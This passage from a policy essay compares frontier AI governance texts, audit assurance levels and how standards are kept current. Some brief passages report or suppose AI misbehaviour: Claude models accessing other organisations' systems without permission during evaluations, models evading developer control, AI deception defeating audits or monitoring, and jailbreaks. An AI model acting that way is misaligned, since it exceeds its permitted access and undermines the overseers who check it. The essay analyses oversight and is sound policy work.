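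Four more questions determine whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should supply the detail: who has the expertise, who can update the text quickly enough, whose interests are closest to the public's, and whether the higher body can supervise the lower one.

Schuett and colleagues applied these questions to nine safety practices from a 2023 British government paper. They found that reporting duties could already be quite specific, because governments know roughly what information they need and companies have reasons to withhold it. They thought requirements to test for dangerous capabilities should stay general for now, even in voluntary standards, because the best way to draw out a model's abilities varies by model and the developer usually knows most about it. To prevent misuse, standards bodies could set an objective, such as a level of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts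 that get around a model's safeguards), and let developers choose the technique.

Schuett and colleagues group outcome-based and management-based requirements with principles because all three are less specific than a rule that names a behaviour. Yet an auditor could measure compliance with an outcome-based requirement such as a numerical limit on successful jailbreaks, but not with a principle such as "safe and secure".

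The paper recommends that legislators begin mainly with high-level duties, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent experts should closely supervise how developers fulfil these duties, and some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. Governments should also urgently build up their own expertise. As good practices emerge and regulators learn more, the requirements should probably become more like rules.

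Regulation does not always move from principles to rules. US nuclear regulators started with detailed rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s, because the rules had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and seemed too burdensome. However, those regulators initially knew more about the technology than the industry did, which is not the case with AI.

The recommendations depend on seven assumptions:

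- People understand the risks poorly, and the risks change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators lack expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.
- Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

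Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be better if any of these assumptions is wrong. The assumption about judging practices is the most doubtful. Finding a flaw in an argument is often easier than constructing a good one, but this mainly helps a regulator to reject bad safety cases. To accept a safety case, the regulator needs some idea of what would be good enough, which is much of what it would need to write a rule.

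### The case for judging outcomes

In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a study Microsoft helped to fund, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue that if the law requires an outcome, the regulator only has to decide whether the company achieved it. The test is then the same for a machine's decision as for a person's. A duty of "reasonable care" is harder to apply, because judges normally imagine themselves in the place of the person who acted, and they cannot do this with an AI system. For these duties, Reed and colleagues suggest requiring the system to perform at least as well as a human would. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 already sets a similar standard, the safety of "careful and competent human drivers".

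They also criticise the EU's AI Act for specifying processes in detail. An official can confirm that a company ran its tests and completed its documents without judging whether either was any good. Following the specified processes improves safety only if legislators correctly predicted which ones would prevent harm. A process that suits credit scoring, for example, may be inappropriate for moderating online content.

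One example is the Dutch tax authority, whose automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit claimants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence, which supports the view that an outcome duty can make an organisation responsible for what its software does.

Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* draws another lesson from the same scandal, in which the authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families. No published standard set an acceptable error rate, so nothing forced the authority to correct the system before the harm accumulated. This lesson is compatible with the first, since the outcome duty determined who was responsible afterwards, and a numerical limit might have alerted people to the problem earlier.

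An AI system can also match human performance on average but fail more severely. Suppose that a bank's staff handle 100,000 applications a day and make 100 mistakes each day. An AI system that makes no mistakes for 99 days and 10,000 on the hundredth has the same average, but the bank could be unable to correct that many mistakes at once. Reed and colleagues warn of a similar danger across companies, because AI agents that share training data and underlying models may all make the same choice at the same time.

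They acknowledge that outcome duties are weaker in practice than they look. Once a regulator publishes guidance, a company that follows it can often expect lenient treatment, so a duty that seems absolute becomes closer to due diligence. Companies may also prefer to monitor their systems less, because good records can be used against them as evidence.

An outcome test works well for bad loan decisions, which are frequent and usually reversible. A frontier model might cause a catastrophe, so the regulator has to judge the developer's tests and safeguards in advance, as regulators do with aircraft software.

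### Risk tiers in the EU Code of Practice

Just Security proposes testing any AI rule by whether a regulator can use it to judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, only partly passes this test. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to developers of models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

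The chapter requires each developer to write a safety framework and to consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each danger, the developer must define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The developer decides what makes a risk acceptable, leaves a safety margin, and may go ahead with the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

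An auditor can check that the tiers exist and are measurable, but the code does not specify where each tier begins. For example, two companies might test whether a model can take over ten simulated computer networks without help. The first starts its dangerous tier at three networks and the second at eight. A model that takes over six is in the dangerous tier at the first company and below it at the second. An auditor could reach a definite verdict at each company, but the verdicts would conflict. To fail the second company, a regulator would have to show that its tier was not "appropriate", which is a matter of judgement.

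Other parts of the code set an external requirement. For instance, a developer must send an initial report within two days if its model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Auditors could disagree about whether a disruption was serious, but once they agreed that it was, they could check whether the report was sent on time.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts numbers on severity. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind:

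- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

After an incident, two assessors could count the victims and agree. Beforehand, they would have to decide whether the risk was "material", and the law sets a threshold for severity but not for probability. One assessor might consider a yearly chance of one in 10,000 material, while another might not. The severity threshold also applies to each incident separately, so none of ten incidents with 40 victims each would count as catastrophic, even though together they would harm 400 people.

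The main duty applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must write, publish and follow a framework covering ten subjects, including their capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and security of model weights. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

An auditor can easily check whether the framework covers all ten subjects, but whether the company followed it is harder to check when its promises are vague. If the company promised to run 200 specific biology questions on every model before release, the auditor can look for the results, whereas almost any test would satisfy a promise of "appropriate testing". A company that makes precise promises takes a greater legal risk than a vaguer competitor. The law still makes published commitments enforceable,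 as British law does with offshore safety cases, although no California official has to approve a framework first.

New York came closer to an external standard. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that replaced this prohibition with duties modelled on California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents.

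The prohibition would have let the state act against a company with a weak framework, even if the company followed it perfectly. However, "unreasonable" is a principle, so auditors would probably have disagreed about borderline cases. The amended law is easier to test because it requires less of the framework's content.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The accord calls for four layers of checks on frontier models, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), an internal team confirms that these controls work, an external auditor assesses them, and an independent committee of the board oversees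 everyone involved. The accord is not legally binding, although Trump described it as morally binding.

According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies agreed in December that each would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each would have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The agreed dates do not include a deadline for the auditors to finish.

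These "minimum standards" are internal, so each auditor may have to apply a different minimum unless the companies agree on common ones. The signatories did promise to meet regularly and develop shared standards. One part of the accord does require an outcome, saying that companies should ensure their models do not hack or access other systems in unintended ways. A single confirmed intrusion would show that a company had failed, but an auditor who finds none cannot conclude that none will occur. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without permission during evaluations.

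The table applies the two-assessor test to clauses from all four texts.

| Text | What the developer must do or has agreed to do | Could an auditor return a pass or fail? | Who sets the criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Define at least one measurable risk tier that the model has not reached | Yes | The code requires a tier, and the developer decides where it starts |
| EU Code | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | Only against the developer's criteria | The developer |
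| SB 53 | Publish a framework on ten subjects | Yes | The law |
| SB 53 | Follow that framework | Only where it is precise | The developer |
| RAISE Act | Report a safety incident within 72 hours | Yes, once the auditor knows when the clock started | The law |
| Accord | Hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | Yes | The accord's signatories |
| Accord | Have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Yes for their existence, no for their quality | The developer |

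The duties imposed on developers from outside mostly concern publishing, reporting and hiring. All these texts rely on the developer's own criteria for whether a model is safe enough to release.

### What an auditor needs

An auditor needs evidence and a criterion to judge it by. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the evidence. It calls for independent experts with access to confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims, and to compare developers' practices with their own policies, the law and good industry practice.

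They also want the audit to cover the whole company, because an accurate finding about one system can mislead readers about the rest. A company's public chatbot may be well controlled while an internal research model has broader permissions and weaker safeguards. Changing a filter after the audit can make the audit's results outdated. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may help when software divides the task into small steps. A secure public service offers little protection if thieves can copy the model's weights from a poorly guarded server. Audit reports should therefore state their assumptions and lapse when those assumptions no longer hold.

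Auditors must also be independent, which is difficult if the developer chooses and pays them. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors, and disclosure of financial ties. They also propose a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US listed companies. The White House accord requires an external auditor, but Stan and Mascellino report no rules about who qualifies.

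### Four levels of confidence in an audit

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how long the auditor works, what the auditor can see and which errors could remain.

| Level | Duration | Access and evidence | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
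| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of training and test records; safety cases; records of decisions; interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring equipment |
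| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; checks on the computing hardware; unannounced inspections by several separate teams | Completely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests but largely accept what the company tells them about everything else. They might report that in three weeks they found no evidence that the model could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they also repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They could then confirm, for example, that the company had followed its release procedure. From AAL-3 upwards, they also look for deception, and somebody other than the company has to pay them.

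In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

These levels differ from the similarly named assurance levels in aviation and industry. DO-178C's level A means that a software failure could be catastrophic, whereas AAL-4 means that the audit's conclusion is very unlikely to be wrong, even if that conclusion is that the company's safeguards are very poor. A harmless model could therefore receive a higher-level audit than a very dangerous one.

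A standard could still use severity to determine how thoroughly outsiders check a developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest higher assurance levels where a mistaken audit would do more harm, much as IEC 61508 requires a more independent assessor at higher safety integrity levels. Such a standard would still have to specify which findings are acceptable.

### METR's review of Anthropic

An outside review can reach a judgement without a fixed pass mark. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In an October 2026 review of the section of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said its best guess was that this claim was correct.

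However, METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

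On these findings, Anthropic would pass a standard that required the reviewer's best estimate of the risk to be low, but fail one that required evidence strong enough to rule out misalignment with confidence. METR had no such standard to apply, so it explained its reasoning and left readers to draw their own conclusions.

The review was probably more informative than a pass or fail would have been. Readers learned from it that the reassurance might not last as models become more capable, and it showed the value of confidential access. But a regulator or customer cannot easily base a decision on a best guess that comes with serious criticism. A future standard could require both a written assessment and a verdict against a stated criterion.

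### Federal minimum standards and the fear of entrenchment

The signatories of the White House accord acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn their commitments into law. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would go further, requiring developers of advanced AI to take part in a federal testing programme before releasing it. Brundage and colleagues also want the government to approve standards for auditors and to require audits when it buys AI.

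Schuett and colleagues write that a more rule-heavy regime could include approved training procedures, a list of prohibited model capabilities, and limits on computing power. A federal minimum standard could also combine a measurable outcome with outside testing. A hypothetical clause might read: "Before release, an accredited assessor shall make 1,000 secret attempts to obtain prohibited help with biological weapons. The model's safeguards shall block at least 990."

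Two assessors using the same attempts would agree on the result, and a model that really blocks only 98% of such attempts would have about a 1% chance of passing. But the pass mark is less strict than it looks. If safeguards block 99% of attempts and an attacker can make 100 independent ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The right number therefore depends on how often attackers can try, whether the company bans them after a few tries, and how much harm one success would do. Someone also has to update the secret attempts as new jailbreaks appear.

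Some fear that detailed federal rules would lock in today's methods. Schuett and colleagues give an example. For several years, developers taught models to refuse harmful requests mainly by training them on human feedback, but research in 2024 suggested that changing how a model internally represents harmful behaviour might work better. If a law had required the first method, companies would have had less reason to develop the second. The best way to avoid this is to specify the result, as the invented clause does. Where that is impossible, the law could allow alternatives proven to be equivalent, as Britain's approved codes of practice do.

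Some also fear that only the largest firms could afford to comply. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million a year. An AAL-1 audit would therefore cost about 0.1% of revenue for a company at California's $500 million revenue threshold, and 3% to 6% for a start-up with $10 million in revenue. A revenue threshold like California's spares small firms this expense, but it would also exempt a small firm that built a very dangerous model.

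Vague rules can favour large firms too. Just Security argues that they leave the hardest choices to whoever has the most resources to make them, and that companies in standards groups have reasons to keep the text vague. When no official benchmark exists, courts may judge a system by its developer's own documents. Uncertainty can also keep a law from taking effect. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died in 2025 after critics complained that they could not evaluate it because ministry officials would write the requirements later.

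The Trump administration has so far preferred cooperation to regulation, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). US employment law offers some evidence about how regulation can work. Congress banned hiring practices that cause unjustified disparities between groups, but did not say how to measure those disparities. In 1978 federal agencies issued guidelines explaining how to compare pass rates, what difference should cause concern and how to show that a test predicts job performance. This gave employers and regulators something specific to check. But the agencies wrote the guidelines for paper-and-pencil tests, and Just Security points out that nobody has produced an equivalent for the AI systems that now screen applicants.

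## How standards are reviewed and kept current, and the pressure of 2025 and 2026

A requirement that names a test or a limit is easier to check than a principle, but it usually goes out of date sooner. Standards bodies therefore review each document at fixed intervals, normally every five years. AI now changes so much in five years that legislators, researchers and insurers are looking for faster ways to revise requirements.

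### How ISO and CEN review a standard

ISO asks its members to review each international standard at least once every five years, in a procedure called systematic review. The committee then confirms the standard unchanged, amends or revises it, or withdraws it. An amendment changes particular clauses, while a revision produces a new edition. Technical specifications and publicly available specifications come up for review at least every three years, as ISO told the OECD in a survey response.

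CEN reviews its standards in a similar way. Every quarter it starts 20-week ballots on the European standards that have reached five years, according to CEN's *Review of European Standards*. If a European standard is identical to an ISO one, CEN follows ISO's decision.

The review only decides whether to change the text, and the drafting comes afterwards. A standard that just misses one quarterly batch waits up to three months for the next. If the new edition then takes as long to draft as the average harmonised standard written in Europe, which is 3.1 years, it appears about 8.7 years after the old one:

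5 + 0.25 + 0.4 + 3.1 ≈ 8.7 years.

A committee can start a review early if it sees a problem, and a light revision may take less time. But under the normal timetable, the AI Act's first harmonised standard, on quality management, would not come up for review until about 2031.

### Nineteen years for DO-178C and seven for ED-324

DO-178C appeared 19 years after DO-178B. Arun Subbarao of the software company Lynx, quoted in Military Embedded Systems' *DO-178 continues to adapt to emerging digital technologies* (2021), said the main aims of DO-178C were to remove ambiguity and allow newer techniques, such as mathematical proof and object-oriented programming.

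The revision came after 19 years but changed relatively little. Level A gained only five objectives, and the structural coverage required at each level stayed the same. DO-178B went out of date slowly because it specifies the evidence developers must produce and lets them choose the programming language and tools. RTCA put much of the new material in separate supplements, one for each technique, so it did not have to rewrite the core. The delay was still a problem for companies that wanted certification credit for mathematical proofs.

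ED-324, the aviation standard for machine learning, is still nearing its first edition after seven years of work. SAE and EUROCAE set up their joint committee in 2019. The committee was working on draft 5B at its 24th plenary meeting in December 2023, according to SAE Update (2024). A ballot that closed in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

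EUROCAE has kept postponing its target publication date. In mid-2025 it was aiming for 31 December 2025. By August the target was June 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* now gives 31 December 2026. Over about 17 months, the expected wait for publication has shortened by only about five months.

The first edition will also be narrow. It covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service, and it allows them only up to level C. It excludes information security and human factors. The committee chose these limits as a precaution with a new technology, which is sensible for aircraft. A second edition is to add techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. But reinforcement learning is already central to how companies train frontier models, so a body that wrote AI standards at this pace would always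 be writing for an earlier generation of models.

### How far capability moves between reviews

METR measures AI progress with a "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…*, estimated that the time horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. After t months it has therefore grown by a factor of

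2^(t/3.6).

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, used a doubling time of roughly four months. The table gives both.

| Interval | Growth if the doubling time is 3.6 months | Growth if it is 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| One CEN ballot (20 weeks) | 2.4 times | 2.2 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 8 times |
| 2 years | 100 times | 64 times |
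| 3 years, the review interval for technical specifications | 1,000 times | 500 times |
| 5 years, the review interval for standards | 100,000 times | 33,000 times |

The figures for the longer intervals are calculated from a growth rate and are not forecasts. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. A 100,000-fold increase would make that 2.7 million hours, or about 1,350 years of full-time work, and nobody has tasks that could measure it. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post based on earlier METR data, also found tenfold yearly growth but predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027.

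Even if the trend continued, a 100,000-fold increase in the length of software tasks a model can complete would not make requirements obsolete at the same rate, because many of them do not depend on task length. The hospital assistant's separate blocking program, for example, is equally useful however capable the model is. A task also falls within the time horizon if the model succeeds half the time, whereas safety requirements usually concern much rarer failures. Trout and colleagues say that reliability is improving more slowly than capability.

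Other requirements age quickly, especially those that use a test to separate dangerous models from harmless ones. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about one hour, so one-hour software tasks would have distinguished them from weaker models. A model with a horizon of 27 hours would probably complete nearly all of these tasks, and an assessor would learn little from the test. Anthropic had the same problem with its quick biology tests.

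A requirement can also become outdated when people find new uses for an unchanged model. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of AutoGPT, a program from early 2023 that used a language model to carry out multi-step plans. Developers had assumed that models that only produced text could not do this, so no internal audit had tested for it. Similarly, a model that can write software may become more dangerous as separate tools for biological design improve.

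Some requirements last much longer than others. Most of DO-178B lasted 19 years, while Anthropic revised its definition of automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. No one has calculated a general rate at which requirements become obsolete, such as a doubling time. Standards bodies could start collecting the evidence by recording at each review which clauses they changed and whether the reason was new technology, an incident or poor drafting.

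### Faster ways to change a requirement

A standard can keep its main text stable and put the details that change fastest in an annex, which a smaller body can amend. The AI Act does something similar with its threshold of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk. The European Commission can change the figure without a full new law, although the Parliament and the Council can object. This makes updates quick, but it gives the body that controls the annex a lot of power, since a small change to a number can exempt a whole group of companies.

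An accident or a test result that reveals a new ability can also trigger a review. This avoids wasting effort on clauses that still work, but the review can still take years. The second 737 MAX crash was in 2019, and the FAA did not issue its revised guidance until 2024. For the most severe failures, waiting for an incident would mean waiting for the catastrophe. Test results give earlier warning, provided that the tests can still detect new abilities.

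An expiry date pushes a committee to act when it otherwise would not. ISO keeps a publicly available specification for three years and can extend it only once, by up to three more. ISO/PAS 8800, the carmakers' AI document from 2024, must become another kind of document by about 2030, or ISO will withdraw it. If the replacement is late, assessors may have no current text. A safer rule would keep the old requirements in force but make new certificates issued under them valid for less time.

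In 2025, NIST started a pilot project on "zero drafts" to save time at the beginning of the standards process. Its staff collect comments and write a first full text on a topic, such as how to document or test AI systems, then offer it to a standards body as a starting point. A committee that begins with a complete text can skip some early arguments about scope and structure. But it still has to reach consensus, and an existing text can still draw many comments, as ED-324 did with 1,800.

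Manheim and colleagues want a permanent board to develop and update audit standards, like the bodies that maintain accounting rules. They argue that writing additional fixed standards is "actively harmful", because companies face a growing number of inconsistent documents that soon become outdated. In their view, an audit standard suited to ChatGPT at its release would have been completely insufficient by the end of 2023. The board would examine a company's safety culture and how it develops its models, as well as the finished product.

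A permanent board could act faster than a committee that meets a few times a year. It would still have to write down criteria so that all auditors applied the same ones, and those criteria would in effect be standards. It would also be an attractive target for lobbying. Manheim and colleagues themselves warn about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the body meant to regulate it.

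### Insurers as standard setters

Insurers have a financial reason to keep requirements current, because they pay when safeguards fail. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the new hazards of electricity. Trout and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI agents. Specialist bodies would maintain prescriptive standards and update them as incident trends changed, and insurers could make compliance a condition of cover. Companies would pool incident data so that insurers could learn from more than their own claims.

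Insurers normally set prices from years of loss data. Trout and colleagues think this will not work for AI agents, because the agents will have changed by the time the data exist. They want insurers to rely more on current evidence, such as performance tests and attempts by specialists to make the system fail. An insurer could then raise the price or add a condition when the policy is renewed, without waiting for an international vote.

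Insurers have so far shown little sign of knowing enough to do this well. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey reported mature controls for autonomous agents. Some insurers are excluding AI from their policies. The proposal's lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to benefit if the market grows.

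The incentive is weakest at the highest severities, because an insurer cares about losses it might have to pay, and a catastrophe could cost more than it owns. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could also produce claims from thousands of customers at once. For dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, Trout and colleagues look to other arrangements, including government support and a shared fund for frontier developers. Insurers could therefore keep requirements current for ordinary business losses, but governments cannot rely on them to do so for the top severity level.

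### Review clauses in the EU Code and SB 53

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice reassess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think that the framework, or their compliance with it, has become inadequate. Each update needs a version number, a date and a record of what changed and why.

California's SB 53 also requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the law's definitions, such as "frontier model", which currently means a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

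An auditor can easily check the dates, the record of changes and the published justification, but will find it harder to tell whether the review was thorough, because a company could comply by rereading its framework and changing nothing. Both clauses mainly keep the companies' own documents current, and neither requires an updated framework to protect people at least as well as the previous one.

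### The Commission's plan to cut six years to four

On 6 October 2026 the European Commission proposed new rules for European standards, as The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reported. They would replace a regulation from 2012, which adapted poorly to fast-moving technologies and particularly to software, according to Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*. The Commission expects to reduce the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes the main measures:

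- The standards bodies would have clearer deadlines.
- Companies could use interim documents to support a claim of compliance while the full standard was still in progress.
- The Commission could make more use of specifications from outside the official European bodies, and other organisations could help with urgent or specialised work.
- The Commission's own "common specifications" would be a fallback.

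The Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal.

CEN and CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity* breaks down the current average of 6.1 years. The Commission takes about 1.7 years to prepare and adopt its request. Drafting takes 3.1 years for a standard written in Europe and 4.4 for one based on ISO or IEC work. Another 1.2 years pass before the Official Journal cites the standard, though the Commission has since shortened its part of that stage. CEN and CENELEC conclude that they account for only around half of the time. They have an interest in sharing the blame, but the figures for the first and last stages come from the Commission's own evaluation.

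Faster drafting alone would therefore be unlikely to save two years. Removing the outside review of harmonised drafts might produce standards sooner, but assessors might not be able to apply them. Standards that do not need this review take 2.6 years to draft if the work starts in Europe and 2.7 years if it starts at ISO or IEC, which is about six months and 21 months less, respectively, than standards that do. But the reviewers check whether a draft is clear enough to support the law, and officials had found that a lack of suitable technical detail was one of the main problems with the AI drafts.

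The AI Act's quality management standard took about three years and five months from the Commission's request to citation. That was faster than the 4.3-year average for those stages, but it still missed its deadline by a wide margin. Interim documents could have given companies guidance while they waited. However, a company might spend a year complying with an interim text that the committee then changes.

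Common specifications could fill a gap more quickly, because the Commission does not need consensus among the national standards bodies. Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, warned in its policy brief *Common Specifications* that extending their use before the wider reform could cause fragmentation and uncertainty. Even if the plan works, four years is long enough for METR's measure to grow 10,000-fold at the current rate. The reform would help with parts of a standard that age slowly, but thresholds and test sets would still need a separate, faster procedure.

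### What frequent review costs

Companies need time to adapt when a standard changes. When the Commission adopted new harmonised standards for medical devices, including one on symbols, it gave manufacturers five years, according to RAPS's *Commission gives medtech companies 5 years to adapt to symbols standard*. If a committee published a new edition every year with the same transition period, six editions could be valid at once. Two assessors could then reach different verdicts on the same product because they used different editions.

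A new edition may also require a new assessment. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, two of the cheapest frontier audits a year would cost a start-up with $10 million in revenue 6% to 12% of that revenue. An assessor could reduce the cost by checking only the revised clauses if the model had stayed the same, but unchanged models are uncommon in AI.

Every review also favours organisations that can afford to attend. A large company can assign several people to a committee permanently, while a small one may have to take staff away from customers to attend a meeting. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which two other small-business groups co-signed, welcomed the aims of the Commission's reform but asked for stronger representation. If committees met more often without funding for wider participation, the largest developers would probably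 gain influence.

Finally, a review can loosen a requirement as easily as tighten it. Anthropic loosened its own policy more than once, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules before they applied. Some loosening is justified, because a test that no longer detects anything wastes money. A standards body could let a small group tighten a limit quickly but require a public explanation and a wider vote to relax one. Anyone proposing to relax a limit would then have to produce evidence that it was unnecessary.

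### Fixed duties and dated lists

Legislators often avoid having to revise rules by referring to the "state of the art". The Code of Practice, for example, expects developers to keep their frameworks at least at that level. Such a requirement can prevent a company from relying on a method that experts have abandoned. But assessors may disagree about what the state of the art is, especially when the leading companies keep their best methods secret. A company might learn only in court that its safeguards were out of date, as the tugboat owner without a radio did in 1932.

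A precise clause has the opposite weakness. "The developer shall run these 1,000 prompts" gives a clear verdict but loses its value once developers have trained their models on the prompts. A standard can use both forms by separating a lasting duty from a dated list of tests. For the hospital assistant, it might read:

1. "The assistant shall not display a dose above the hospital's listed maximum for the patient."
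2. "Before each release, the assistant shall pass every test in the edition of Annex A in force on the day the assessment begins."
3. "The standards body shall review Annex A every six months, and within 30 days of any reported overdose of a kind that the tests do not cover."
4. "The body shall publish its reasons for each change. It may lower a pass mark or remove a test only after public consultation."

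The invented first edition of the annex could contain three tests:

| Annex A, edition of 1 December 2026 | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| 10,000 secret records from adult patients | No displayed dose above the maximum |
| 1,000 secret records from newborns | No displayed dose above the maximum |
| 500 records of children whose weight someone has entered in pounds instead of kilograms | The assistant questions the weight in at least 495 |

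Two assessors can agree on which edition applies and whether the assistant passes. If the developer later lets the assistant read handwritten notes, and it mistakes 1.0 milligrams for 10, the body can add a handwriting test without revising the duty. The transition period for the new test could be much shorter than five years, because the developer would not have to redesign its whole process.

The lasting duty applies between editions, so a developer that knew about the handwriting problem could not defend itself by pointing out that Annex A did not yet mention it. However, the first clause requires an outcome that no one can fully confirm before release, so until someone is harmed, the quality of the protection depends mostly on the annex. If the standards body lacks the money or expertise to review the annex every six months, hospitals will be relying on a certificate that looks recent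 but is based on an old list.
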